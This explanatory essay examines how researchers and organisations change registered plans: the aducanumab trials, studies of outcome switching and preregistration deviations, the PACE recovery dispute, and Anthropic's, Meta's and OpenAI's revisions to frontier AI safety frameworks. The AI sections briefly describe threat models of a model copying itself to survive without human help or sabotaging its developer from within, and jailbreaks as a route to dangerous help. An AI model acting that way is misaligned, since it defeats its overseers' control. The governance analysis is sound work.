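In 2015 the drug company Biogen began EMERGE and ENGAGE, two identically designed trials of aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Each trial enrolled about 1,650 patients with early disease, who received monthly infusions of a placebo, a low dose or a high dose. The primary endpoint was the change in a dementia score over 78 weeks. The score runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse.

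The plan included an interim futility analysis that combined the data from both trials. According to *Amyloid-β and α-Synuclein Immunotherapy*, an independent group carried out the analysis and found that the drug was unlikely to meet its primary endpoints. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019.

Biogen then analysed about three more months of data, and the two trials gave different results. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that in EMERGE the average score worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and by 1.35 on the high dose. This 22% smaller decline met the primary endpoint. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* reports that in ENGAGE the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group. In October 2019 Biogen announced that the futility analysis had been wrong and that the company would seek approval.

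The futility analysis had pooled two trials whose results turned out to be diverging. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports that EMERGE would have looked favourable if Biogen had analysed it separately, so EMERGE might have continued under a rule that judged each trial by itself.

Reversing a futility decision doesn't by itself create a false positive, as long as the threshold for success didn't assume the trial would stop. The problem was that Biogen decided which trial to rely on after seeing both. If a drug is useless, the chance that at least one of two trials passes a one-sided 2.5% test is about 4.9%. The chance that both pass is about 0.06%, which is why a second trial is such valuable confirmation.

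Biogen argued that the trials disagreed because more patients had received the full dose in EMERGE than in ENGAGE. While the trials were running, it had raised the high dose for carriers of a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's. Biogen made this change before anyone knew the results, but used it to explain them only afterwards. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* objects that such after-the-fact analyses should suggest hypotheses for new trials, not decide whether a drug works. The early stop had also left the data incomplete. Only 874 patients finished EMERGE and 938 finished ENGAGE, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*.

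In November 2020, ten of the eleven members of an FDA advisory committee voted against aducanumab and none voted in favour. They cited the conflicting trials and the risk of swelling in the brain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through an accelerated procedure that accepts a substitute measure thought likely to predict benefit. That measure was the removal of amyloid plaques, so the approval did not depend on the endpoint on which the two trials had conflicting results. Three of the advisers resigned in protest, and the FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked for an independent investigation of the agency's contacts with Biogen. The European regulator refused to approve the drug in December 2021.

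The FDA required a further trial to confirm aducanumab's benefit. In April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in randomised trials. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, saying that it was redirecting its resources and had no concerns about safety or effectiveness. Biogen also ended the confirmatory trial, so it remained unknown whether the results of EMERGE or ENGAGE were more accurate.

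## How often do researchers change registered plans without saying so?

Biogen announced its reversal on aducanumab, so anyone could debate it. Most changes to a study's plan get no such attention. Readers learn of them only if the authors mention them or someone compares the original plan with the published article. Several teams have made that comparison for large batches of studies, and most of the changes they found had not been disclosed.

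### Clinical trials

Trial plans used to be hard to get, so for *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) went through the paper files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark. They compared the protocols of 102 randomised trials approved in 1994 and 1995 with the resulting articles. For 82 trials, the protocol or the article named a primary outcome (another term for the primary endpoint). In 51 of these (62%), the primary outcome differed in some major way between the two documents. Most often, the article demoted a planned primary outcome (26 trials) or left it out (20). In 11 trials, the article gave a primary outcome that appeared nowhere in the protocol. None of the articles acknowledged a change.

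The changes favoured significant results in 16 of the 51 trials, favoured non-significant results in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest, so they don't clearly show that authors swapped disappointing outcomes for significant ones. Chan's team found clearer bias in how fully authors reported their results. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for others (pooled odds ratio), as they would be if authors fully reported 71% of significant results and 50% of the others. The team also asked the investigators whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although all 42 had left some out.

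*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in autumn 2015 against its plan. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials, which lets investigators change an outcome if the article declares the change and gives a reason. The team therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting. They took each plan from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, from the public registry entry as it stood then.

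Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Most discrepancies involved secondary outcomes. The articles left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, more than five per trial. They reported primary outcomes more fully, though the articles for 13 trials omitted at least one.

Both of these checks compared the article with a single version of the plan. But investigators can update a registry entry at any time, and if they update it to match the article, someone who reads only the current entry won't see the change. Registries keep the past versions of each entry. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) downloaded these versions for 1,746 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017.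 Investigators had changed the registered primary outcome after the trial started in 23% of the trials, and after publishing their results in 8%.

Holst's team then compared a random sample of 292 trials with their articles. In 161 (55%), the primary outcome had changed at some point. In 41 of those, the latest registry entry agreed with the article, and only the registry history showed the change. Two of the 161 articles mentioned a change. One explained that the new outcome was a more sensitive and direct measurement, and the other explained that some outcomes would appear in a separate paper.

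Companies changed their registry entries in 47% of trials, compared with 14% for other sponsors. Holst and colleagues suggest that companies may be better at keeping entries up to date. If an academic team changes its outcome but never updates its entry, the registry history won't show the change. Holst's team found no significant difference between sponsors in mismatches between the last entry and the article.

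Authors in some other fields were more forthcoming than the German trialists. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changed primary outcomes in 19 of 87 registry entries, and study authors justified the change in print for eight of the 19. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* looked at studies that track a health measure before and after an intervention. Their authors justified 28% of the outcomes that differed from the protocol.

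### What journals and authors said when told

Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. Each letter stated what the plan had listed and what the article reported, without commenting on motive. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published theirs online.

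The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, a comparison that took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. It and *JAMA* also cited lack of space, although the articles included many unplanned outcomes.

The editors of *Annals* raised a more serious objection, that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but it doesn't answer the letters, because the team would have accepted any change that the article declared. The editors' stronger complaint was that registry entries are often vague or out of date. A carelessly completed entry will differ from the article even if nobody changed the plan. However, none of the *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial started, so readers had only the registry.

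Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in a companion paper that twenty teams of authors replied to the published letters. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only one trial report received a correction. Three apologised for the wrong thing, saying they should have updated the registry to match the article. That would have made their trials like Holst's 41, where the current entry looks fine.

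The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a better argument. They had settled their outcomes before anyone unblinded the data, whereas Goldacre's team, following CONSORT, counted any change made after the trial began. The investigators may be right that nothing they did could have biased the trial, but readers would need to know about the change to judge that. Goldacre's team also found three different sets of planned outcomes for the trial, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

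### Psychology and its neighbours

Trialists often register because the law or a journal requires it, but the first psychologists to preregister did so voluntarily. *Psychological Science* awarded a badge to articles with a preregistered plan, and *Comparing dream to reality* covers all 23 articles that earned one between February 2015 and November 2017. The study's researchers had to exclude 11 of the articles' 38 plans, either because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basics such as a sample size or a statistical model.

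They compared the other 27 studies with their plans on six points: the hypothesis, the variables, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, the procedure and the analysis. Two studies followed their plans throughout, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion rules (12).

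Sample sizes were less of a problem. Eleven studies missed their target, usually by a few people, and six of them reported it. One team had promised to stop at 80 children, recruited an 81st by mistake, and reported the error.

The researchers sent their judgments to the original authors and changed 14 of 162 after hearing back. Some disagreements remained, with several authors saying that removing duplicate internet addresses from an online sample was too routine to mention in either document. There was no agreed standard for what needed disclosing, which probably explains some of the undisclosed changes.

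van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, repeated the exercise with 300 studies. They too found frequent undisclosed deviations, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. Many plans also lacked the detail that another researcher would need to run the study. Neither problem had improved over time, although authors who used a more comprehensive template generally wrote better plans. The sample came from a prize scheme and the badge programme, so these researchers had sought recognition for preregistering.

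Researchers also add and drop whole hypotheses. According to *The Uptake of Preregistration*, 52% of the 459 registered psychology studies in one examination left out a planned hypothesis, and 57% added a new one. In sports science, more than two-thirds of preregistered articles reported hypotheses that weren't in the plan. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, found the problem less often in replications, where an earlier study has set the hypothesis.

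### Why the rates differ

The headline figures run from 55% to 89%, but each team was counting something different.

| Source | What the team compared | What counted as a discrepancy | Studies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Latest protocol, including amendments, with the articles (82 trials) | A major difference in a primary outcome | 62% |
| Goldacre and colleagues | Plan from before the trial with the article (67 trials) | Any undeclared difference in a primary or secondary outcome | 87% |
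| Holst and colleagues | Registry versions after the start with each other and with the article (292 trials) | Any change to a primary outcome, declared or not, including details such as timing | 55% |
| *Comparing dream to reality* | Preregistered plan with the article (27 studies) | An undisclosed departure on any of six points | 89% |

A trial with one primary outcome and a dozen secondary ones has many more chances of a discrepancy if checkers count all thirteen, which explains much of the 87%. Holst's figure drops to 23% if one counts only major changes, where investigators added or removed a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. That is the closest match to what Chan's team counted, and it is much lower than their 62%. The Danish trials began long before public registration became routine, so investigators may have become more careful since. But Chan's team worked from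 full protocols and Holst's from registry entries, so the difference between the two figures isn't a reliable measure of change over time. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite covered 27 studies of primary outcomes and reported a median of 31% of trials with discrepancies, with the middle half of the studies between 17% and 45%.

The checkers also have to use judgement. Holst's reviewers, working separately, often disagreed about whether an article's primary outcome matched the registry. Their agreement score was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 48 of the 292 articles, the authors never said which outcome was primary.

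Vague plans lower the measured rates of deviation. If a plan says only that the researchers will "use regression", almost any regression will comply, and *Comparing dream to reality* gave such plans the benefit of the doubt. It also mentions a review of gambling studies that couldn't score about 41% of its items because the plan or the article gave too little detail. A low rate of deviation can therefore mean either that researchers followed their plans or that the plans specified little.

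These percentages measure how often a reader who trusts the article will be wrong about what the researchers had planned, and that happens a lot. They don't measure rates of misconduct, or even of bias. Goldacre's team deliberately didn't judge whether a change was reasonable. One group of trialists complained that the project counted minor slips in registry entries along with real outcome switching, which is a fair description.

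### PACE: a change that everyone could see

By contrast, the researchers who ran PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, announced and explained a change to their plan, and people were still fighting about it years later. All 641 patients could receive specialist medical care. One group had only that, and the other three each added a therapy: cognitive behavioural therapy, graded exercise (a programme of steadily increasing activity), or pacing (adapting activity to the illness).

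The 2007 protocol for the PACE trial defined recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome by four criteria: fatigue, physical function, the patient's own rating of improvement, and whether the patient still met the definitions of the illness. For physical function, a patient had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a questionnaire. When White, Goldsmith and colleagues reported how many patients had recovered, in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (2013), they lowered that threshold to 60 and loosened the other three criteria. Patients had needed a score of 65 or below to enter the trial, so someone could enter at 65, fall to 60, and meet the new criterion for physical function.

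Under the new definition, 22% of patients recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy, 22% with graded exercise, and 7% with medical care alone. The investigators said in print that they dropped the threshold of 85 because about half of the working-age population would score below it.

The investigators had identified the change and given a reason, but they hadn't dated it. Wilshire and colleagues (2018) report in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* that the investigators said only that they had decided "before the analysis occurred". Wilshire's team found no earlier document recording the change, and no published evidence that the trial's steering committee had approved it. The date matters because patients and therapists in PACE knew who was getting which treatment, and the investigators had published the main results, including scores on the same physical function questionnaire,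 in 2011. A decision made before the recovery analysis could still have come after those results.

The 2013 article didn't report recovery under the original definition. Outsiders could calculate it only after a tribunal ordered the release of patient data in 2016. Wilshire and colleagues then found recovery rates from 3% to 7% in the four groups, with no significant difference between them.

Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that the original criteria had been superseded. They said the thresholds were so high that hardly anyone in any group could meet them, which left differences too small to be significant. They reported trying several definitions, all specified before the analysis. The overall rates varied with the definition, but the same two therapies always did best. They also thought the new rates agreed better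 with other research.

Their statistical point is good. Each group had about 160 patients, so 7% against 3% is roughly 11 people against 5, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. The original definition was therefore poorly suited to comparing treatments. But this doesn't justify the 22% figure, which patients would read as their chance of getting well. A definition of recovery that overlaps with the criteria for being ill enough to enrol is hard to defend, whenever the investigators chose it.

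Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, trace the dispute to differing views of what a protocol is. They regard it as a contract, and they say the PACE investigators treat it as a preliminary plan they can keep improving. Neither view quite settles the matter. A contract with a mistake in it may need changing, and a test of recovery that half of healthy adults would fail looks like a mistake. But population scores for this questionnaire had existed since the 1990s, so the investigators could have spotted the problem before they chose 85. Someone who had signed up to the 2007 definition might well have accepted a lower threshold, but seems less likely to have accepted one below the entry requirement.

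### When to depart from a plan, and how to report it

Everyone in these disputes accepts that researchers sometimes should depart from a plan. For example, a planned test may assume that two groups vary by the same amount, and running it when the data show otherwise can give a misleading answer. Daniël Lakens's *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) discusses five situations in which researchers may need to depart from their plan: something unforeseen happens, the plan contains an error, it leaves something out, an untested statistical assumption fails, or a background assumption of the study is false (for example, a manipulation meant to make people anxious doesn't).

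Lakens asks researchers to weigh two effects of departing from a plan. A departure can make the conclusion more valid, because the analysis fits the data better, but it can also make the test less severe, so that a false claim passes more easily. In one of the badge-winning psychology studies, the researchers found four participants who plainly hadn't followed the instructions, and the plan had no rule for excluding them. Keeping them would have added noise, but dropping them meant choosing the sample after looking at the answers. The researchers dropped them, said that this was not in the plan, and reported that including them changed none of the results.

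That last step, reporting the planned analysis next to the new one, is the usual remedy, and *Comparing dream to reality* suggests it too. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the departure, which hardly matters if both analyses give the same answer. If the PACE investigators had published both sets of recovery rates in 2013, the argument would have been about which definition of recovery was better, and nobody would have needed a tribunal to find out the rates under the old one. Researchers who can't report the planned analysis, for instance because they never managed to collect the planned measurement, can only explain why.

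Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton's *Best Laid Plans* (2024) offers a table for reporting departures from a registered plan. Each row gives the original wording, what the researchers did instead, why and when they changed it, and how the change might affect a reader's view of the results. The council that used last year's rent table could easily fill in a row. Its plan was for the auditors to rework 400 claims by hand. They did so twice, because they had the wrong table the first time, and they found this out after counting 26 errors. The corrected count is 18, which turns a fail into a pass. The timing is the most uncomfortable entry to report and the most useful, because it shows that the auditors had already seen a failing count when they made the change.

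Trial guidelines call for much of the same information. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, authors should report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned. The checklist wording doesn't call for a date for these changes, which was missing in PACE. Under SPIRIT 2025, each protocol should carry a version date, and investigators should plan how they will tell the people affected about important amendments.

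Disclosing a departure from the plan does not correct the error rate. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) proposes a way to adjust for it by treating a departure as an analysis that researchers report only if the data come out a certain way. Suppose a researcher would report an unplanned comparison only if its z were above 1.5. If there is no real effect, about 6.7% of such comparisons would be reported, and 37% of those would also be above 1.96. The false-positive rate among reported comparisons is therefore 37%, not 2.5%. Bringing it back to 2.5% would require a z of about 2.93. The calculation depends on researchers saying honestly what result would have led them to report the comparison, and few people could give an answer as exact as "above 1.5".

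Researchers also disagree about how far a study may depart from its registered plan. The same paper cites a survey in which 83% of respondents supported departures as long as the authors disclosed them, but some would allow almost any change and others very few.

All this advice depends on authors noticing when they depart from the plan, and on somebody checking. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) report in *RegCheck* that, in a survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34% had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in the *PLOS* journals, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration and 10% discussed how it related to the manuscript. Cummins and colleagues think some authors don't know they have deviated, because checking is tedious.

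They have built a tool to speed up the comparison. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in the plan and the article, and a language model judges whether they match. The tool quotes the passages beside each judgement so the user can overrule it. It is of little use when the plan lacks detail, and it compares only the documents it is given. If a team has already rewritten its registry entry to match the article, the user has to know to get the older version.

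## How have AI developers revised the limits they set for themselves?

AI developers keep their own records of changes to their limits, whereas trial investigators can't quietly rewrite the history of a registry entry because someone else keeps it. A developer with a frontier safety framework writes the rule, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can usually change the rule without asking anyone outside the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can trace what changed.

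### What a framework commits a developer to

Frontier safety frameworks tie each dangerous ability to the safeguards a developer must have before proceeding. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its existing models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

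Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. It could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay releasing them, or both if they advanced faster than its safeguards. It would test a model every three months and whenever the model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for them to do so while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous.

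Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test suggested that a model was close to ASL-3 before the security measures were ready. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a better one and amend the policy, with its board's approval, before it resumed training. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

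In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its own policy.

### A late test and a longer interval

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024 and also listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the specified tests without amending the policy. It had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin.

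Anthropic promised to keep better track of the missing techniques. In the other three cases, it changed the policy by extending the interval from three months to six, clarifying the wording about replacing tests, and dropping the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

Anthropic did well to disclose the three-day delay, which nobody outside the company could have discovered, and to report it alongside the change it prompted. It also had a sensible reason for the change, having found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods.

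Being three days late is a reason to allow an extra week or two, but Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six. Its own figures give a rough idea of the effect. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training are worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. That is a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Training itself could add almost another factor of four before the next test was due. Together these come to about 5.3 under the old interval, which is within the sixfold margin, and about 6.9 under the new one, which exceeds it. Anthropic had a fair case for each change, but the longer interval made the margin more necessary, and the same revision removed the margin. The changelog gives no estimate of the combined effect.

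### Pausing becomes a last resort

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced version 2.0 as more flexible, while "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) itself repeats that commitment in its opening, but the procedure behind it became less strict.

Under version 1.0, if a model reached a test's threshold before the required security was ready, Anthropic would stop training before analysing the risk. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures instead. These could include blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw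 the model or delete the weights, though it expected to need this only rarely. It would still pause training of any new model at least as capable as the one that needed stronger security, until that security was ready.

Interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard. The argument for them is that a pause would add nothing if they met this requirement. The argument is weakened by the fact that two of the company's own executives decided whether the measures met it, while the company had a valuable product waiting.

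Anthropic disclosed this change less well than it disclosed the late tests. Its changelog entry for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes, including the longer interval, but neither that entry nor those for versions 2.1 and 2.2 mention interim measures. A reader who relied on the announcement and the changelog would have concluded that the commitment to pause was intact.

Meta has also changed what its framework prescribes for a model rated as high-risk. In the version published in February 2025, the consequence was "Do not release". A later version changed this to "Deploy with mitigations". The earlier framework already allowed Meta to release such a model once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate, so the main change is in the default. A team unsure whether its mitigations work would hold the model back under the old wording, but under the new wording it starts from the assumption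 that the model will be released.

Whether the new default is reasonable depends partly on how Meta releases a model. Meta can keep safeguards on and repair them when people use the model through its own service, but people who can download the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, a problem Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy. Readers can find the new wording by comparing the two versions, but the change counts as an open revision only if Meta also identified it and gave a reason.

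### If a rival goes first

A developer that pauses alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. Several frameworks therefore contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause widened between its first and second versions. OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

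| Clause | What has to happen first | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Consult governments, and make the case in public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act |
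| OpenAI (2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | Announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |

Anthropic's first exception to its promise to pause covered something close to a war, but the second covered ordinary competition, and the company could use it before a rival had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle. The company put the new clause in a footnote and left it out of the changelog, so many people who knew about the promise probably didn't know about the exception.

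OpenAI's clause is stricter in some ways, because the company has to confirm what happened and announce that it is relaxing its safeguards. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Staying more protective than the rival is also easy if the rival has hardly any safeguards, and the clause then depends mostly on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

An escape clause written in advance is better than an override invented under pressure because it tells people what they are relying on. Rivals pulling ahead is about the most foreseeable problem with a pause, so developers can plan for it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind went further by describing some safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry and warning that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

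### Which thieves count

The ASL-3 security standard concerns the theft of model weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to be highly protected against attackers such as criminal hackers, corporate spies and its own employees. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to anyone a foreign state had compromised and to every "sophisticated insider", defined as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time.

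In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses don't depend much on insiders stealing a model's weights. It expected the danger from weapons to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Those people would be more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a trick, called a jailbreak, than to get the weights from one of the few employees able to steal them. Anthropic's concern about a model that automates AI research was that it might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft either. On its web page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote.

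Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because the company hadn't said how many employees could get the relevant access, and it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could keep out criminal gangs if it wasn't secure against its own employees, since hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. He added that a stolen model could spread widely even if the thief had taken it for another purpose.

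Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had in mind a lower standard that didn't cover theft by sophisticated insiders. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower standard even without its limits on how fast data can leave its network, one of the main measures it built for ASL-3.

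Anthropic disclosed the change, dated it, quoted the old wording and gave reasons. "Quietly" is therefore fair only in that the company drew little attention to the change. But the changelog doesn't mention that the company was about to need the standard, which a sceptical reader would most want to know.

The justification is harder to assess. If jailbreaks are the easier route to an unguarded model, it makes sense to put more effort into preventing them. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, and instead made it in the month when the stricter standard would have started to become a burden. Karnofsky's account suggests that lack of time may have been part of the reason. If it was, the changelog should have included it.

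### Anthropic drops the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to resist state-backed attackers, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet these recommendations alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others raced ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

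Anthropic (2026) also described problems it had met in practice. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear moments of alarm that would persuade governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

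Anthropic still makes a limited promise to delay "highly capable" models, which it defines by how much they could accelerate research, particularly AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own precautions are worse than theirs.

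Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the delay doesn't apply where the company thinks the danger is likely to arise. If Anthropic then goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must explain this in a Risk Report, a new document it publishes every three to six months. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on policy changes, must approve the report.

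Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the two promises don't apply (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026). On Zhu's scale of verbs, "consider" is well below the "commit" and "will" of 2023.

### Pressure on the people who read the tests

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes an argument that doesn't depend on rivals. He thinks the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement about its own models. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could do the company enormous damage. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked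 the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

The council's auditors had the same problem with their £5 errors. When the consequence is severe and the measure leaves room for judgement, people who can't change the consequence will be tempted to adjust the measure. A milder consequence makes it easier to be honest, and Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be franker because an alarming conclusion no longer forces the company to stop.

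Karnofsky thinks that a target works best if people can reach it. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks, a goal that was difficult but possible. The next set of goals was so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that they wouldn't need the full standard soon. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. Karnofsky admits that embarrassment over a missed goal is a weaker incentive than having to stop training.

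Another remedy for pressure on the people who judge the tests is to give the job to somebody else, as clinical trials do with their data monitoring committees. Karnofsky's argument shows that a company shouldn't both judge the tests and suffer the consequence, which is at least as good a reason to bring in an outside judge as to remove the consequence.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and approve the reviewers. But reviewers can only comment on the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision, with the approval of the board and the Trust in some cases.

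### What people thought they had been promised

Many critics accept that a pause by Anthropic alone might have achieved little, but they complain that the company had already benefited from promising one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects evidence of what people had understood the policy to mean. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to break it. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment from its second page. After version 3.0, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move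 them.

Habryka thinks this impression made it easier for people to defend working at Anthropic and shielded them from critics. Mowshowitz adds that many people concerned about AI saw the policy as a compromise, in which they could accept Anthropic building powerful models because it had agreed to stop under certain conditions. They had already given that acceptance before the policy was revised.

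Anthropic can reply, as Karnofsky does, that it never claimed the policy was permanent. Version 1.0 included a procedure for changing it, and from version 2.0 Anthropic warned in the escape clause that it might lower its safeguards because of a rival. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

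The escape clause doesn't fully cover what Anthropic did, as Mowshowitz points out. The clause applied when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, but under version 3.0 Anthropic may be the first to cross one. The company also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones push ahead, had not yet arisen.

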